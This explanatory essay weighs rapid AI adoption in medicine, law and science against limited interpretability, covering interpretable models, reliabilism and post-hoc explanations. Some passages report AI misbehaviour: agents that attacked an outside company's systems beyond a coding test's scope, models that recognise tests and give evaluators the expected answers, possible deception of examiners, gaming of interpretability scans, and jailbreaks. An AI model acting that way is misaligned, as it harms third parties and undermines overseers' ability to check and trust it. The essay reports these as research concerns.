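# AI in science, medicine, law and education: rapid adoption and the slower growth of understanding how it works

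## What it means to understand an AI system

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks people usually associate with human thought, such as reading an X-ray, summarising a contract or predicting the shape of a protein. Within a few years it has entered laboratories, clinics, law offices and classrooms. Most of these systems are neural networks, which developers train on examples instead of programming step by step. Developers can measure how well a network performs and read every number inside it, but they can explain only part of how it arrives at an answer. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "this lack of understanding is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", as quoted in an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. People disagree about whether this lack of understanding matters,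 and for which uses, partly because "understanding" can mean several things.

### How a neural network learns

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. A program that adds sales tax contains a line of code for doing so, which another programmer can find and read. A neural network contains no such line for its task. It consists of layers of simple calculating units, called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The weights are the strengths of the connections between neurons, and they normally stay fixed after training. The values that the neurons compute are called activations, and they change with each input. The weights and activations together are the model's internals.

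Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, so the network's first outputs are worthless. Chicago Booth describes the procedure for a network that separates pictures of dogs from other pictures. The network produces an answer for a labelled photograph, and the training procedure compares that answer with the label. If the two differ, it adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over millions of images.

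To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight *w*, and its training data contain one example, in which the input is 2 and the correct output is 6. If *w* starts at 0.5, the model outputs 1, which is 5 too low. A common method squares the error, giving (2*w* − 6)², and adjusts *w* in the direction that reduces it. At *w* = 0.5, the slope of this curve is −20. A step of one twentieth of the slope's size raises *w* to 1.5 and the output to 3. The next step raises *w* to 2.1 and the output to 4.2, and further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero.

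A person wrote the rule for changing *w* and supplied the example, and together these produced the value 3. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The distinction hardly matters in the toy model, because anyone can look at *w* and see that the model triples its input. In a large network, no single weight has so plain a meaning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers may come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These roles emerge as training adjusts the weights, without an engineer assigning them, so researchers have to examine the network to find out what they are.

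### Language models and narrower systems

A language model is a neural network that developers train to output the next word of a text (strictly the next token, which may be a piece of a word). As described above, training compares the model's output with the word that actually came next, then adjusts the weights. To write an answer, the model produces one word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026) puts the training text of a modern language model at around ten trillion words, which a person would need about 240,000 years to read. A person encounters perhaps a hundred million words. Ganguli, a physicist at Stanford, likens the method to giving a child random sentences from the internet, telling the child the next word each time and teaching nothing else. No child could learn much that way. After this stage, developers train the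 model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on a type of network called the transformer. Its attention components carry information from one position in the text to another, so the numbers that represent "she" can come to include information about a woman named in an earlier sentence. Other components rework the information at each position. Barez and colleagues describe this process as a running sum, in which each component reads the current list of numbers for a word and adds to it. Researchers can inspect every one of these additions, a level of access that neuroscientists don't have to a living brain.

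Because its training text covers so many subjects, one language model can summarise a judgment, draft a letter to a patient and comment on an essay. Many AI models in medicine are much narrower, and each can do only one task. For example, a network that reads mammograms takes in an image and returns an estimate of the chance of cancer, while a prediction model might use a patient's record to estimate the risk of a return to hospital within a month. A hospital can check a narrow model like these by comparing its outputs with what later happened to patients. A language model is harder to check because it produces free text on any subject, and no fixed list of test questions covers everything that users will ask.

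### A score that anyone can check

Hospitals also rely on prediction tools whose workings are fully known. One is the National Early Warning Score, which nurses in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) use to spot patients whose condition is getting worse. In the current version, set out in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), staff score each of six routine measurements from 0 to 3, with higher scores for measurements further from normal. They add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen, then add up the points.

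Take a feverish patient who is breathing ordinary air:

| Measurement | Range that earns no points | This patient | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 12–20 | 22 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation of the blood | 96% or more | 94% | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 105 | 1 |
| Pulse (per minute) | 51–90 | 108 | 1 |
| Consciousness | alert | alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 38.4 | 1 |
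| Total | | | 6 |

A patient with a total of 5 or 6 needs an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor. At 7, the patient needs an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. Anyone with the chart can confirm the 6 and work out what would change it. If the pulse rises from 108 to 112, it scores 2 points instead of 1 and the total reaches 7. The total also reaches 7 if staff give oxygen and the saturation climbs to 96%, because the patient loses 1 point for saturation and gains 2 for being on oxygen.

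Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model interpretable if its builders have accepted constraints that make it easier for people to follow. One way to train such a model is to minimise the error plus a constant times a penalty for complexity, instead of the error alone. A larger constant produces a simpler model. What counts as simple depends on the data. In a table of patient data, every column means something to a nurse, so a model that uses only a few columns is easy to follow. In a photograph, no single pixel means anything, so a model that used only a few pixels would be no easier to follow. Images, sound and free text are also where neural networks have their advantage over other methods, although Rudin and colleagues argue that designers can make networks easier to understand too.

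The other extreme is the black box, a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without understanding how it gets from one to the other. According to Rudin and colleagues, a system may be a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret or because the formula is too complicated for anyone to grasp. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts consult on the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is an example of the first kind. Publishing a formula removes the secrecy but doesn't make it less complicated, so large language models remain black boxes even when their developers release all the weights. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take about 32 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what the model does with them. Studying individual neurons helps little, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated topics.

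Besides reassuring people, a visible calculation lets them see where a tool will fail before errors accumulate. The Royal College of Physicians warns that the score may mislead in patients with spinal cord injuries. Such injuries disturb the nerves that regulate pulse, blood pressure and temperature, which are three of the six measurements in the score.

Transparency does not make a tool accurate, however. *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units* (Woolfe Loftus, Smith and Aitken, 2025) cites a Dutch study of a higher-care hospital unit in which scores of this kind raised 19 false alarms for every patient who deteriorated. The chart also doesn't show what a given total means for a patient's prospects, so researchers have to count what happened to patients with that total. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive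 Care Units* (Hsiao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines another six-item score, which estimates the risk of a seizure from a recording of brain activity and the patient's history. Earlier work with long recordings had put the risk at about 12% for patients who scored 1. Although the score was simple, researchers had to check patient records to learn whether that figure would hold for the short recordings that most hospitals make. They found that seizures followed 26 of 218 short recordings with a score of 1, again 12%.

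### Three senses of understanding

Understanding an AI system can mean being able to predict its behaviour, including how often it will be wrong on new cases. It can mean being able to explain the internal computation that produces the behaviour (the mechanism). Or it can mean knowing the reasons that make a particular answer right (the justification). In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) draw a related distinction between explainability, which concerns why a system produced an output, and interpretability, which concerns how it works internally. But someone who asks why may want either the justification or the mechanism. A surgeon who asks why a system recommends an operation probably wants to hear about the size and position of the tumour, not the activations that led to the recommendation.

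A nurse using the early warning score can predict the total, describe how it is calculated, and point to the fast breathing and low blood pressure that justify calling a doctor. With a neural network, a person can do one of these things without being able to do the others.

AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind network that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is the standard example of prediction without an explanation of the mechanism. Finding one shape in the laboratory used to take months or years. AlphaFold2 predicts one in minutes, and its makers have published more than 200 million predicted structures. But it is hard to examine what the network learned about proteins, as Chicago Booth notes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) acknowledges that a network that correctly predicts an experiment's result can be useful even if no scientist can explain how it does so,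 but argues that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding.

Past results may also fail to predict how a model handles new inputs, as the one-weight model shows. A model that triples its input and one that adds 4 both turn 2 into 6, so a test on 2 cannot tell them apart. Given 10, the first returns 30 and the second 14. Barez and colleagues say that two large networks can likewise behave the same on every test while one relies on sound patterns and the other on brittle ones.

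Knowing a mechanism inside a model does not guarantee that researchers can predict the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers may establish that one component of a language model retrieves facts about Paris and still not know which other components contribute to the same answer. Altering the component may then fail to change what the model writes. Knowing the mechanism also does not always justify the answer. Suppose researchers trace a network's diagnosis of pneumonia to a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays. They now know how the network reached its answer and that the answer had no medical basis, even if the patient has pneumonia.

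A person can also understand why an AI system's answer is justified without knowing how the system produced it. A lawyer who receives a legal argument from a language model can look up the cited decision and judge whether it supports the point, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line. The reasons that a model writes out may be good ones even if they don't accurately describe its computation. But this kind of understanding isn't available for every task. If a network estimates a patient's chance of a stroke in the next ten years at 8%, the doctor has no source or argument to check, and must rely on the network's record with earlier patients or on some account of how it works.

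### The gap

In their survey, Barez and colleagues define the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Because the definition concerns only mechanism, a thousand more tests of a model would improve predictions of its behaviour without narrowing the gap. A good argument for one of the model's answers would not narrow it either. A person can therefore accept that the gap is wide and deny that it is a reason to hold back from using AI. The definition also includes no unit of measurement, so the survey's warning that the gap may widen as models grow is a judgement about whether it will grow or shrink, not an estimate of its size. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that much research relies on the largely untested assumption that knowing a model's mechanism makes the model safer.

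Some people argue that understanding an AI system should come before relying on it, others that tested performance is enough, and others that the gap between adoption and understanding is smaller than it looks. They disagree about how far people already depend on these systems, how much of a model researchers can explain, whether good test results carry over to new cases, and how much harm the lack of understanding has done so far.

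## The case that understanding should come before reliance

Some people who want understanding to come first worry about large general-purpose models, and want research on how these models work to catch up before society depends on them. Others worry about the narrower tools that score defendants, borrowers and patients, and want courts, banks and hospitals to choose a model that people can understand whenever one does the job equally well.

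### A narrowing window

In *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024), Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, wrote that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles behind them. In "A narrowing window to understand AI", published in *Science* in June 2026, he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned that the chance to catch up might pass. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up*, they want people to keep enough insight to oversee AI systems, not to understand every parameter. They argue that even partial understanding would help if it exposes a risk before that risk becomes too deeply embedded to undo.

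Horvitz and West describe several trends that make AI harder to understand. Developers increasingly use AI to design and improve other AI. People can still see what the resulting system does, but the process that produced it becomes harder to explain, which Horvitz and West call operational opacity. AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, also communicate more and more with one another. Their messages may drift away from human language and reasoning, which would produce interactional opacity. Agents that stay with a person for a long time can build a detailed picture of that person's habits and fears, while people know less and less about the agents. Models may also come to recognise when they are being tested and give the answers that evaluators expect.

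If these trends continue, later researchers will find it harder to understand AI, because they will have to study systems that no person designed, interpret messages that no person can follow and rely on test results that they have reason to doubt. They might also find little support for the work. Horvitz and West describe a subtler danger, that "we will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

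Some of this has begun. *AI creators race to understand their creations* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents working on a coding test attacked an outside company's systems. The incident left so much evidence that outside investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators described as often unreliable. But the investigators could still read one agent's reasoning in plain English, including its remark that the attack was outside the intended scope. The forecast drift away from human language had therefore not happened, at least in this case. If it does happen, investigators would lose this kind of evidence.

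### Grown, not built

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant. The grower chooses the species, water, light and trellis, but not the plant's exact shape. He thinks many of AI's risks follow from this.

One risk is that training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power, although nobody intended it. Asking the model is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive model would deceive the examiner too. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist, where the answer may be informative but isn't reliable. Because researchers can't easily see how models work, it is also hard to prove that the danger is real. When Amodei wrote, he saw no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in realistic conditions, and he thought that looking inside models was the most likely way to find it.

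He makes a similar argument about misuse. Developers try to stop models from helping to make, say, a biological weapon, but users get around the safeguards with tricks known as jailbreaks. Developers can currently discover jailbreaks only by trial and error. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model contains, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

Opacity also keeps AI out of uses where it might do good. Where the law requires lenders to explain their mortgage decisions, they can't leave those decisions to a model nobody can explain. In other financial and safety-critical work, organisations hold back because they can't set limits on a model's errors, and a few errors could be very harmful. Scientists face a milder version when a model predicts patterns in DNA or proteins but gives them little biological insight. Better understanding would speed up adoption in all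 these cases.

Amodei's remedy is a kind of brain scan for models, able to detect a wide range of faults, including a tendency to lie. Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious and expected a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. The powerful systems may well come first, so he describes a race between the two, and would use part of any American lead over China to give interpretability research more time. VandeHei and Allen report that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on stress-testing its models, wrote that checking them for unintended aims was "starting to get really hard" and called for new techniques.

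The scan would work only if developers kept it separate from training. If they trained a model until its scans looked clean, it might learn to produce clean scans but still have the fault. Amodei therefore wants developers to treat the scan like an exam whose questions they must not use for teaching.

His demand concerns the much more powerful systems he expects. Because he thinks they will be so central to the economy and national security, he finds it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". He doesn't ask people to stop using today's models, which his own company sells.

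Other writers focus on the lack of measurement tools. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, a comment from the University of Oxford, argue that better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI are urgently needed. Gasser, Mayer-Schonberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, object that oversight relies on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which fail to capture how models "perform for the test". Better tools would also make the demand for understanding more precise, because a rule that people must understand a system before they rely on it needs a way to tell when they understand it well enough.

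### Interpretable models for high-stakes decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that institutions should use interpretable models from the start for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. Courts and hospitals could do this now. The common alternative is to train a black box and add a post-hoc explanation, usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin is mainly concerned with tabular data, which come in columns such as age, blood pressure or number of arrests.

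She argues that such explanations must be wrong for some cases. If the second model matched the black box completely, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that matches it for 90% of defendants misdescribes it for the other 10%, and a judge can't tell which group a given defendant belongs to.

A second model may also make the same predictions in a different way. Suppose a black box predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions by using race. Defendants could then be told that race was the reason, although the black box never used it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, when it built its own model of the scores and concluded that they depended on race. Even if she is right, a score can burden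 one race more than another without using race as an input.

Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and her main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County in Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS penalises each extra rule. If the penalty is 0.01, it keeps a rule only if the rule lowers the share of wrong predictions by at least one percentage point.

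The shorter model also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, independently of one another, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin gives two further examples. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed just as well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the models' results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

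Rudin also gives a reason to expect equally accurate interpretable models in many fields. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Her argument makes such a model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and finding it can take a great deal of computing. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no one should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well.

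### What later comparisons found

Later studies of tabular data mostly support Rudin. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) studied additive models, which fit a separate curve for each input and add up the values. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes that study's results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews two other studies. One found that black boxes were more accurate on 16 classification tasks in biopharmaceutical research, but only by a limited margin. The other, on public policy problems, found no direct trade-off, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

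On some data, interpretable models perform much worse than black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets with a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. The better of two traditional interpretable models came within 0.04 of the best black box on four datasets but fell 0.19 short on another. The newer XNNTab model, a neural network designed to be interpretable, recovered most of that loss. It came within 0.02 of the best black box on six datasets and fell 0.06 short on the seventh.

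Interactions between inputs can cause such losses. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for older patients with weak kidneys who also take a second drug. A model that adds up separate effects for age, kidney function and the second drug will miss the combination. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models perform worse where complex interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

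Finding a good interpretable model also takes work. Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods with one another, but not with black boxes, on 216 datasets. For sorting cases into two classes, one additive method had a slight lead, but most of the others had no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't show which would do best, so a hospital would have to try several. One method that searches for the smallest adequate decision tree produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method, and they were nearly as accurate, but it took about 100 times as long to train. Rudin accepts this kind of extra work because she thinks a flawed model is worse when the stakes are high.

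Even a model that people can read may not give them a good explanation. *No silver bullet* argues that the reasons people read from a decision tree can include irrelevant conditions. For example, the reason for a patient's result might read "over 60, with low blood pressure and a fast pulse" when every patient with low blood pressure gets the same result. A computer can quickly remove the surplus conditions. The finding weakens the idea that an interpretable model needs no further explanation, but people can still check its calculations.

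Rudin's claim is harder to extend to images. She describes a network that learns typical parts of birds from photographs, such as the head of a blue jay, and classifies a new photograph by its similarity to them. Her colleagues built it from ordinary networks, and it is about as accurate as they are. A user can see which parts the network compared, but the layers that determine the similarity remain hard to interpret. For language, no short list of rules can summarise a court judgment or draft a letter to a patient. A rule against using black boxes where an equally good interpretable model exists would therefore not apply to large language models. For those models, the case for understanding first depends on progress in the kind of research that Amodei describes.

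### The argument step by step

The shared argument has four empirical premises and one value judgement:

1. People are coming to rely on AI for decisions in which errors can do serious harm (empirical).
2. Nobody can adequately explain how many of these systems reach their answers (empirical).
3. Good test results can hide serious faults that a better understanding would expose (empirical).
4. Once institutions depend on a system, its faults become harder to find and correct (empirical, and partly a forecast).
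5. People should not depend on a system for such decisions while it may contain serious faults that they could learn to detect (a value judgement).

The conclusion is that people should understand a system well enough to find its serious faults before they rely on it for such decisions.

Much of the argument rests on the claim that understanding a model exposes faults that tests miss. The evidence for this is better for small models than for large ones. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A published scoring table would let them see the omission at once. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is still largely untested for large neural networks.

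The prediction that faults will become harder to correct matters most to Horvitz and West's argument, because otherwise researchers could catch up later. Rudin's argument depends on it less, since her alternative often exists already. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, people could still dispute the value judgement, because it doesn't account for what people lose while they wait.

### The cost of waiting

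Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, defend readable methods in medicine but also present the case against requiring them. They imagine two models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements with a clear medical rationale and catches 75% of cases. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can fully follow, and catches 85%. Among 1,000 patients heading for cardiac arrest, the opaque model would flag 100 more. If it raises no more false alarms, a hospital that refuses it may let some of those patients die. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

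Waiting to understand a tool before relying on it can also delay knowledge. Biologists would have gone without AlphaFold2's predicted protein structures if they had insisted on first understanding how the network produced them.

Mangalam and Kiyono answer that the choice is often unnecessary. Developers turn to black boxes because they are quicker to build, and a gap in accuracy may only show that nobody has invested enough in an interpretable alternative. They cite Caruana and colleagues, whose interpretable model of pneumonia risk matched black boxes. They also doubt that urgency justifies using black boxes for established medical problems, where decades of research have identified the measurements that matter. But this answer doesn't much help a hospital that must choose this year between the two models in their example.

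How much benefit is lost by putting understanding first also depends on what its advocates ask for. Rudin's rule gives up no accuracy, because it excludes a black box only when an interpretable model does as well. Horvitz and West would accept partial understanding. Amodei wants more time before very powerful systems arrive, though that delay could still postpone cures and discoveries. None of them demands that every system be explained before it is used, which is the position the objection weakens most.

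Mangalam and Kiyono accept an opaque model only if developers have seriously tried and failed to build a readable one, and the opaque model performs substantially better. Users must also probe the opaque model by changing its inputs, studying its errors and checking its results for different groups of patients. A hospital that met these conditions could use the better cardiac arrest model without knowing how it works, as long as such probing would reveal the faults that matter.

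## The case that tested performance is enough

Mangalam and Kiyono would let a hospital use an opaque model only after developers had seriously tried to build a readable one. Some philosophers and doctors reject that condition. They think a hospital should measure how well a model performs on the kind of patients it will serve, compare it with the alternatives and use the best one, even if nobody can explain it. In addition to a high score on old data, they want trials, limits on the model's use and checks after it enters service, much as regulators require for drugs.

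### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The comparison with drugs goes back to a 2019 article by the philosopher Alex John London. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) develops it at length. London described medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Doctors often know that patients who take a drug do better, but have no theory that would have predicted this and can't describe the mechanism. London applied the same three words to neural networks. Medicine deals with this ignorance by testing treatments, and London argued that it should treat AI the same way.

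Aspirin is the usual example. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and doctors prescribed it for seven decades before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, chemicals involved in pain and fever. Surgeons have used general anaesthesia since 1846, yet scientists still debate how it removes consciousness, as *The Latent Space Hypothesis* (2025) points out. Patients would have suffered for a long time if doctors had waited for an explanation.

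The effect of an anaesthetic is easier to judge than that of most AI, however. A surgeon can tell at the first cut that an anaesthetic hasn't worked, but a model that misses one tumour in twenty may look fine to every doctor who uses it. These histories therefore support using an unexplained tool only where somebody has measured its effect, which for AI usually takes a formal comparison.

London's other point was that a plausible theory can be a worse guide than a trial. From the 1890s, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles and the nearby lymph nodes, believing that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Trials that began in the 1970s showed that women lived just as long after less drastic surgery. Many also expected beta-carotene and vitamin A to prevent lung cancer, but researchers stopped an American trial of the supplements in 1996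 because the people taking them had higher rates of lung cancer and death.

London concluded that where knowledge of causes is patchy, a general preference for simple models over accurate ones could lead to deaths. He called this preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* quotes the phrase and responds that designers have a reason to build interpretable systems, because doctors may prefer them to more accurate black boxes, and even an accurate model doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it.

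*Data over dialogue* (2025) reports a related argument that other people's minds are black boxes too. A doctor can give reasons for a diagnosis, but those reasons may not be what led to it. Developers can run a model on thousands of past cases and count its mistakes, which is hard to do with a doctor.

### Reliability as a justification

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) give this view a philosophical basis they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to give true results in the relevant circumstances (summarised in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026). Someone with good eyesight can reasonably believe that a bus is coming without knowing how the eye works. In the same way, Durán and Jongsma argue, staff can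 trust the chemotherapy dose that an opaque program recommends if the program is reliable.

They list four kinds of evidence that a program is reliable:

- **Verification and validation:** developers compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a poor simplification in it.
- **A history of successes and failures:** developers rely on methods of design and coding that have worked before and avoid those that have failed.
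- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the program and its results.

Durán and Jongsma think transparency only moves the problem, so they don't start from it. If a second program explains the first, the user has to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. This objection holds against post-hoc explanations, but not against Rudin's scoring tables, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma are also inconsistent, presenting their theory as one that doesn't require transparency but later describing transparency as necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

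In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) adds that accuracy alone does not make a system reliable. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with random labels, it did no better than chance, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that the score still does not justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which the network did not take into account.

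Durán therefore looks for three types of evidence: technical performance, a sound connection to what scientists know about the subject, and scrutiny by others through debate and replication. On this version, good test scores are not enough. Users must also know enough about the subject to judge whether the task makes sense, but they don't need to know the mechanism.

Reliability is also hard to apply when a doctor and a model disagree. The theory seems to imply that the doctor should follow the more reliable judgment, but Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that which is more reliable can depend on the group of patients. Suppose a model diagnoses 905 of 1,000 patients correctly and a doctor 875, but among the 100 patients over 80, the model diagnoses 75 correctly and the doctor 85. The doctor then seems more reliable for a patient of 84. But if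 the model does better than the doctor on patients with this patient's disease, the two comparisons conflict. Testing narrower groups would help until the groups had too few patients to measure reliability.

### Doubts about explanations

Another part of the case is that the available explanations don't do what people want from them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current post-hoc explanation methods can't justify a decision about a single patient. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes their example, a heat map of the parts of a chest X-ray that counted most towards a diagnosis of pneumonia. The highlighted area covered much of one part of a lung, so a doctor could not tell whether the model had responded to a cloudy patch that suggests infection, the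 outline of the heart or a texture from the X-ray equipment.

People tend to fill this gap by assuming that the model looked at whatever they would have looked at. The heat map can then make a doctor more confident without giving any medical reason for the diagnosis. Other popular methods change the inputs until the prediction changes, which may show which inputs matter to the model but not why they matter medically. A study cited in Communications of the ACM found that leading methods often disagreed about why a model had made a given decision. Most users had no way to resolve the disagreement and might pick the explanation that suited them.

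There is some experimental evidence of false trust. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, describes a study in which people caught fewer obvious errors when a model showed its formula than when it was a black box. This also challenges Rudin's argument, because the formula was the model itself rather than a post-hoc imitation. Ghassemi concluded that doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it learned from a different population. She would reserve explanations for auditors who look for flaws and bias.

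Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, extend these doubts to the law. They argue that a moral or legal requirement should guide people's actions and plans, and that current explanations can't do this. For example, a refused borrower might pay off the debt mentioned in an explanation and still not qualify for the loan under the real model.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that the heat map problem occurs mainly with images. When a model works from a patient's record and an explanation singles out weight and blood sugar, a doctor can consider whether those are sensible reasons for the prediction. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even an approximate explanation can make doctors and AI more accurate together. If so, a hospital could measure the benefit in a trial,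 as it would for any other part of the tool.

Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, argues more broadly in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* that one explanation rarely meets everyone's needs. Engineers want explanations that help them find faults, users want to know when to rely on a system, and regulators want to check for bias and compliance. A 2020 study of 20 organisations found that most used explanations to help their own engineers and seldom gave them to the people affected.

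Newman also argues that explaining a decision doesn't make anyone answer for it. In 2020, students in England learned that a simple formula had helped set their exam grades. It relied partly on their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. Knowing this helped the students protest but did not make the formula fair. Newman wants testing, independent audits and updated liability rules alongside explanations. She also suggests that it may be better not to use deep learning at all for some high-stakes decisions. Her argument therefore doesn't establish that testing is enough, even though it shows the limits of explanations.

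### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Cassie Kozyrkov, then Google's chief decision scientist, asked an audience in 2018 to choose between two spaceships, according to Communications of the ACM. The first has never flown, but exact equations describe how it works. The second has flown successfully for years, but nobody knows how it works. The second looks safer as long as the ship stays the same and the next journey resembles the earlier ones. Critics of the drug comparison doubt that either condition holds for AI.

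**Models change.** Developers often retrain models, partly because performance declines as patients and record systems change. Aspirin, by contrast, is the same molecule today as in 1899. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and receives different diagnoses. The newer one isn't necessarily better. Users also learn from experience when to trust a model, and an update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites research in which teams of people and models became much less accurate after an update, until the people adjusted.

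*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026), a workshop report, agrees with London that people can establish that something works without knowing how it works, but says the difficulty is that AI systems are unstable. An obvious response is to lock the model and test every new version. Stier (2026), in *Lost in digitalization*, distinguishes locked models from adaptive ones, which keep learning after approval, but warns that even a locked model may behave unpredictably if it draws on new kinds of data.

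Testing every version also takes time. If a trial lasts two years and developers update the model every three months, the hospital will be using a model eight versions newer than the one tested when the results arrive. Developers can quickly test a new version on stored cases, but this doesn't show how it affects patients. Locking the model avoids this problem, but its performance can then decline as conditions change.

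**Models receive new kinds of input.** Human bodies are similar enough that doctors often expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary care. A model's performance also depends on the local scanners, records and mix of patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a warning that a model may perform much worse at another hospital in the same city.

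Ratti and Zuchowski answer that a drug isn't reliable by itself either. Researchers have to find the dose, timing and type of patient for which it works, and the limits beyond which it doesn't. Developers should do the same for a model and record the data, equipment and users it needs, how it performs for different groups, and what it is for. Evidence that a model works where they built it applies elsewhere only if the new setting falls within those limits.

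In one of their cases, Poore and colleagues reported in 2020 that a model could detect 32 types of cancer from traces of microbes in tumour samples, with 95% to 100% accuracy. Three years passed before Gihawi and colleagues showed, in 2023, that the result was invalid. Much of the supposed microbial DNA was probably human, and some of the microbes that the model relied on live in extreme environments and had never been found in people. Gihawi and colleagues discovered this by checking the data against what biologists already knew, without working out the model's mechanism.

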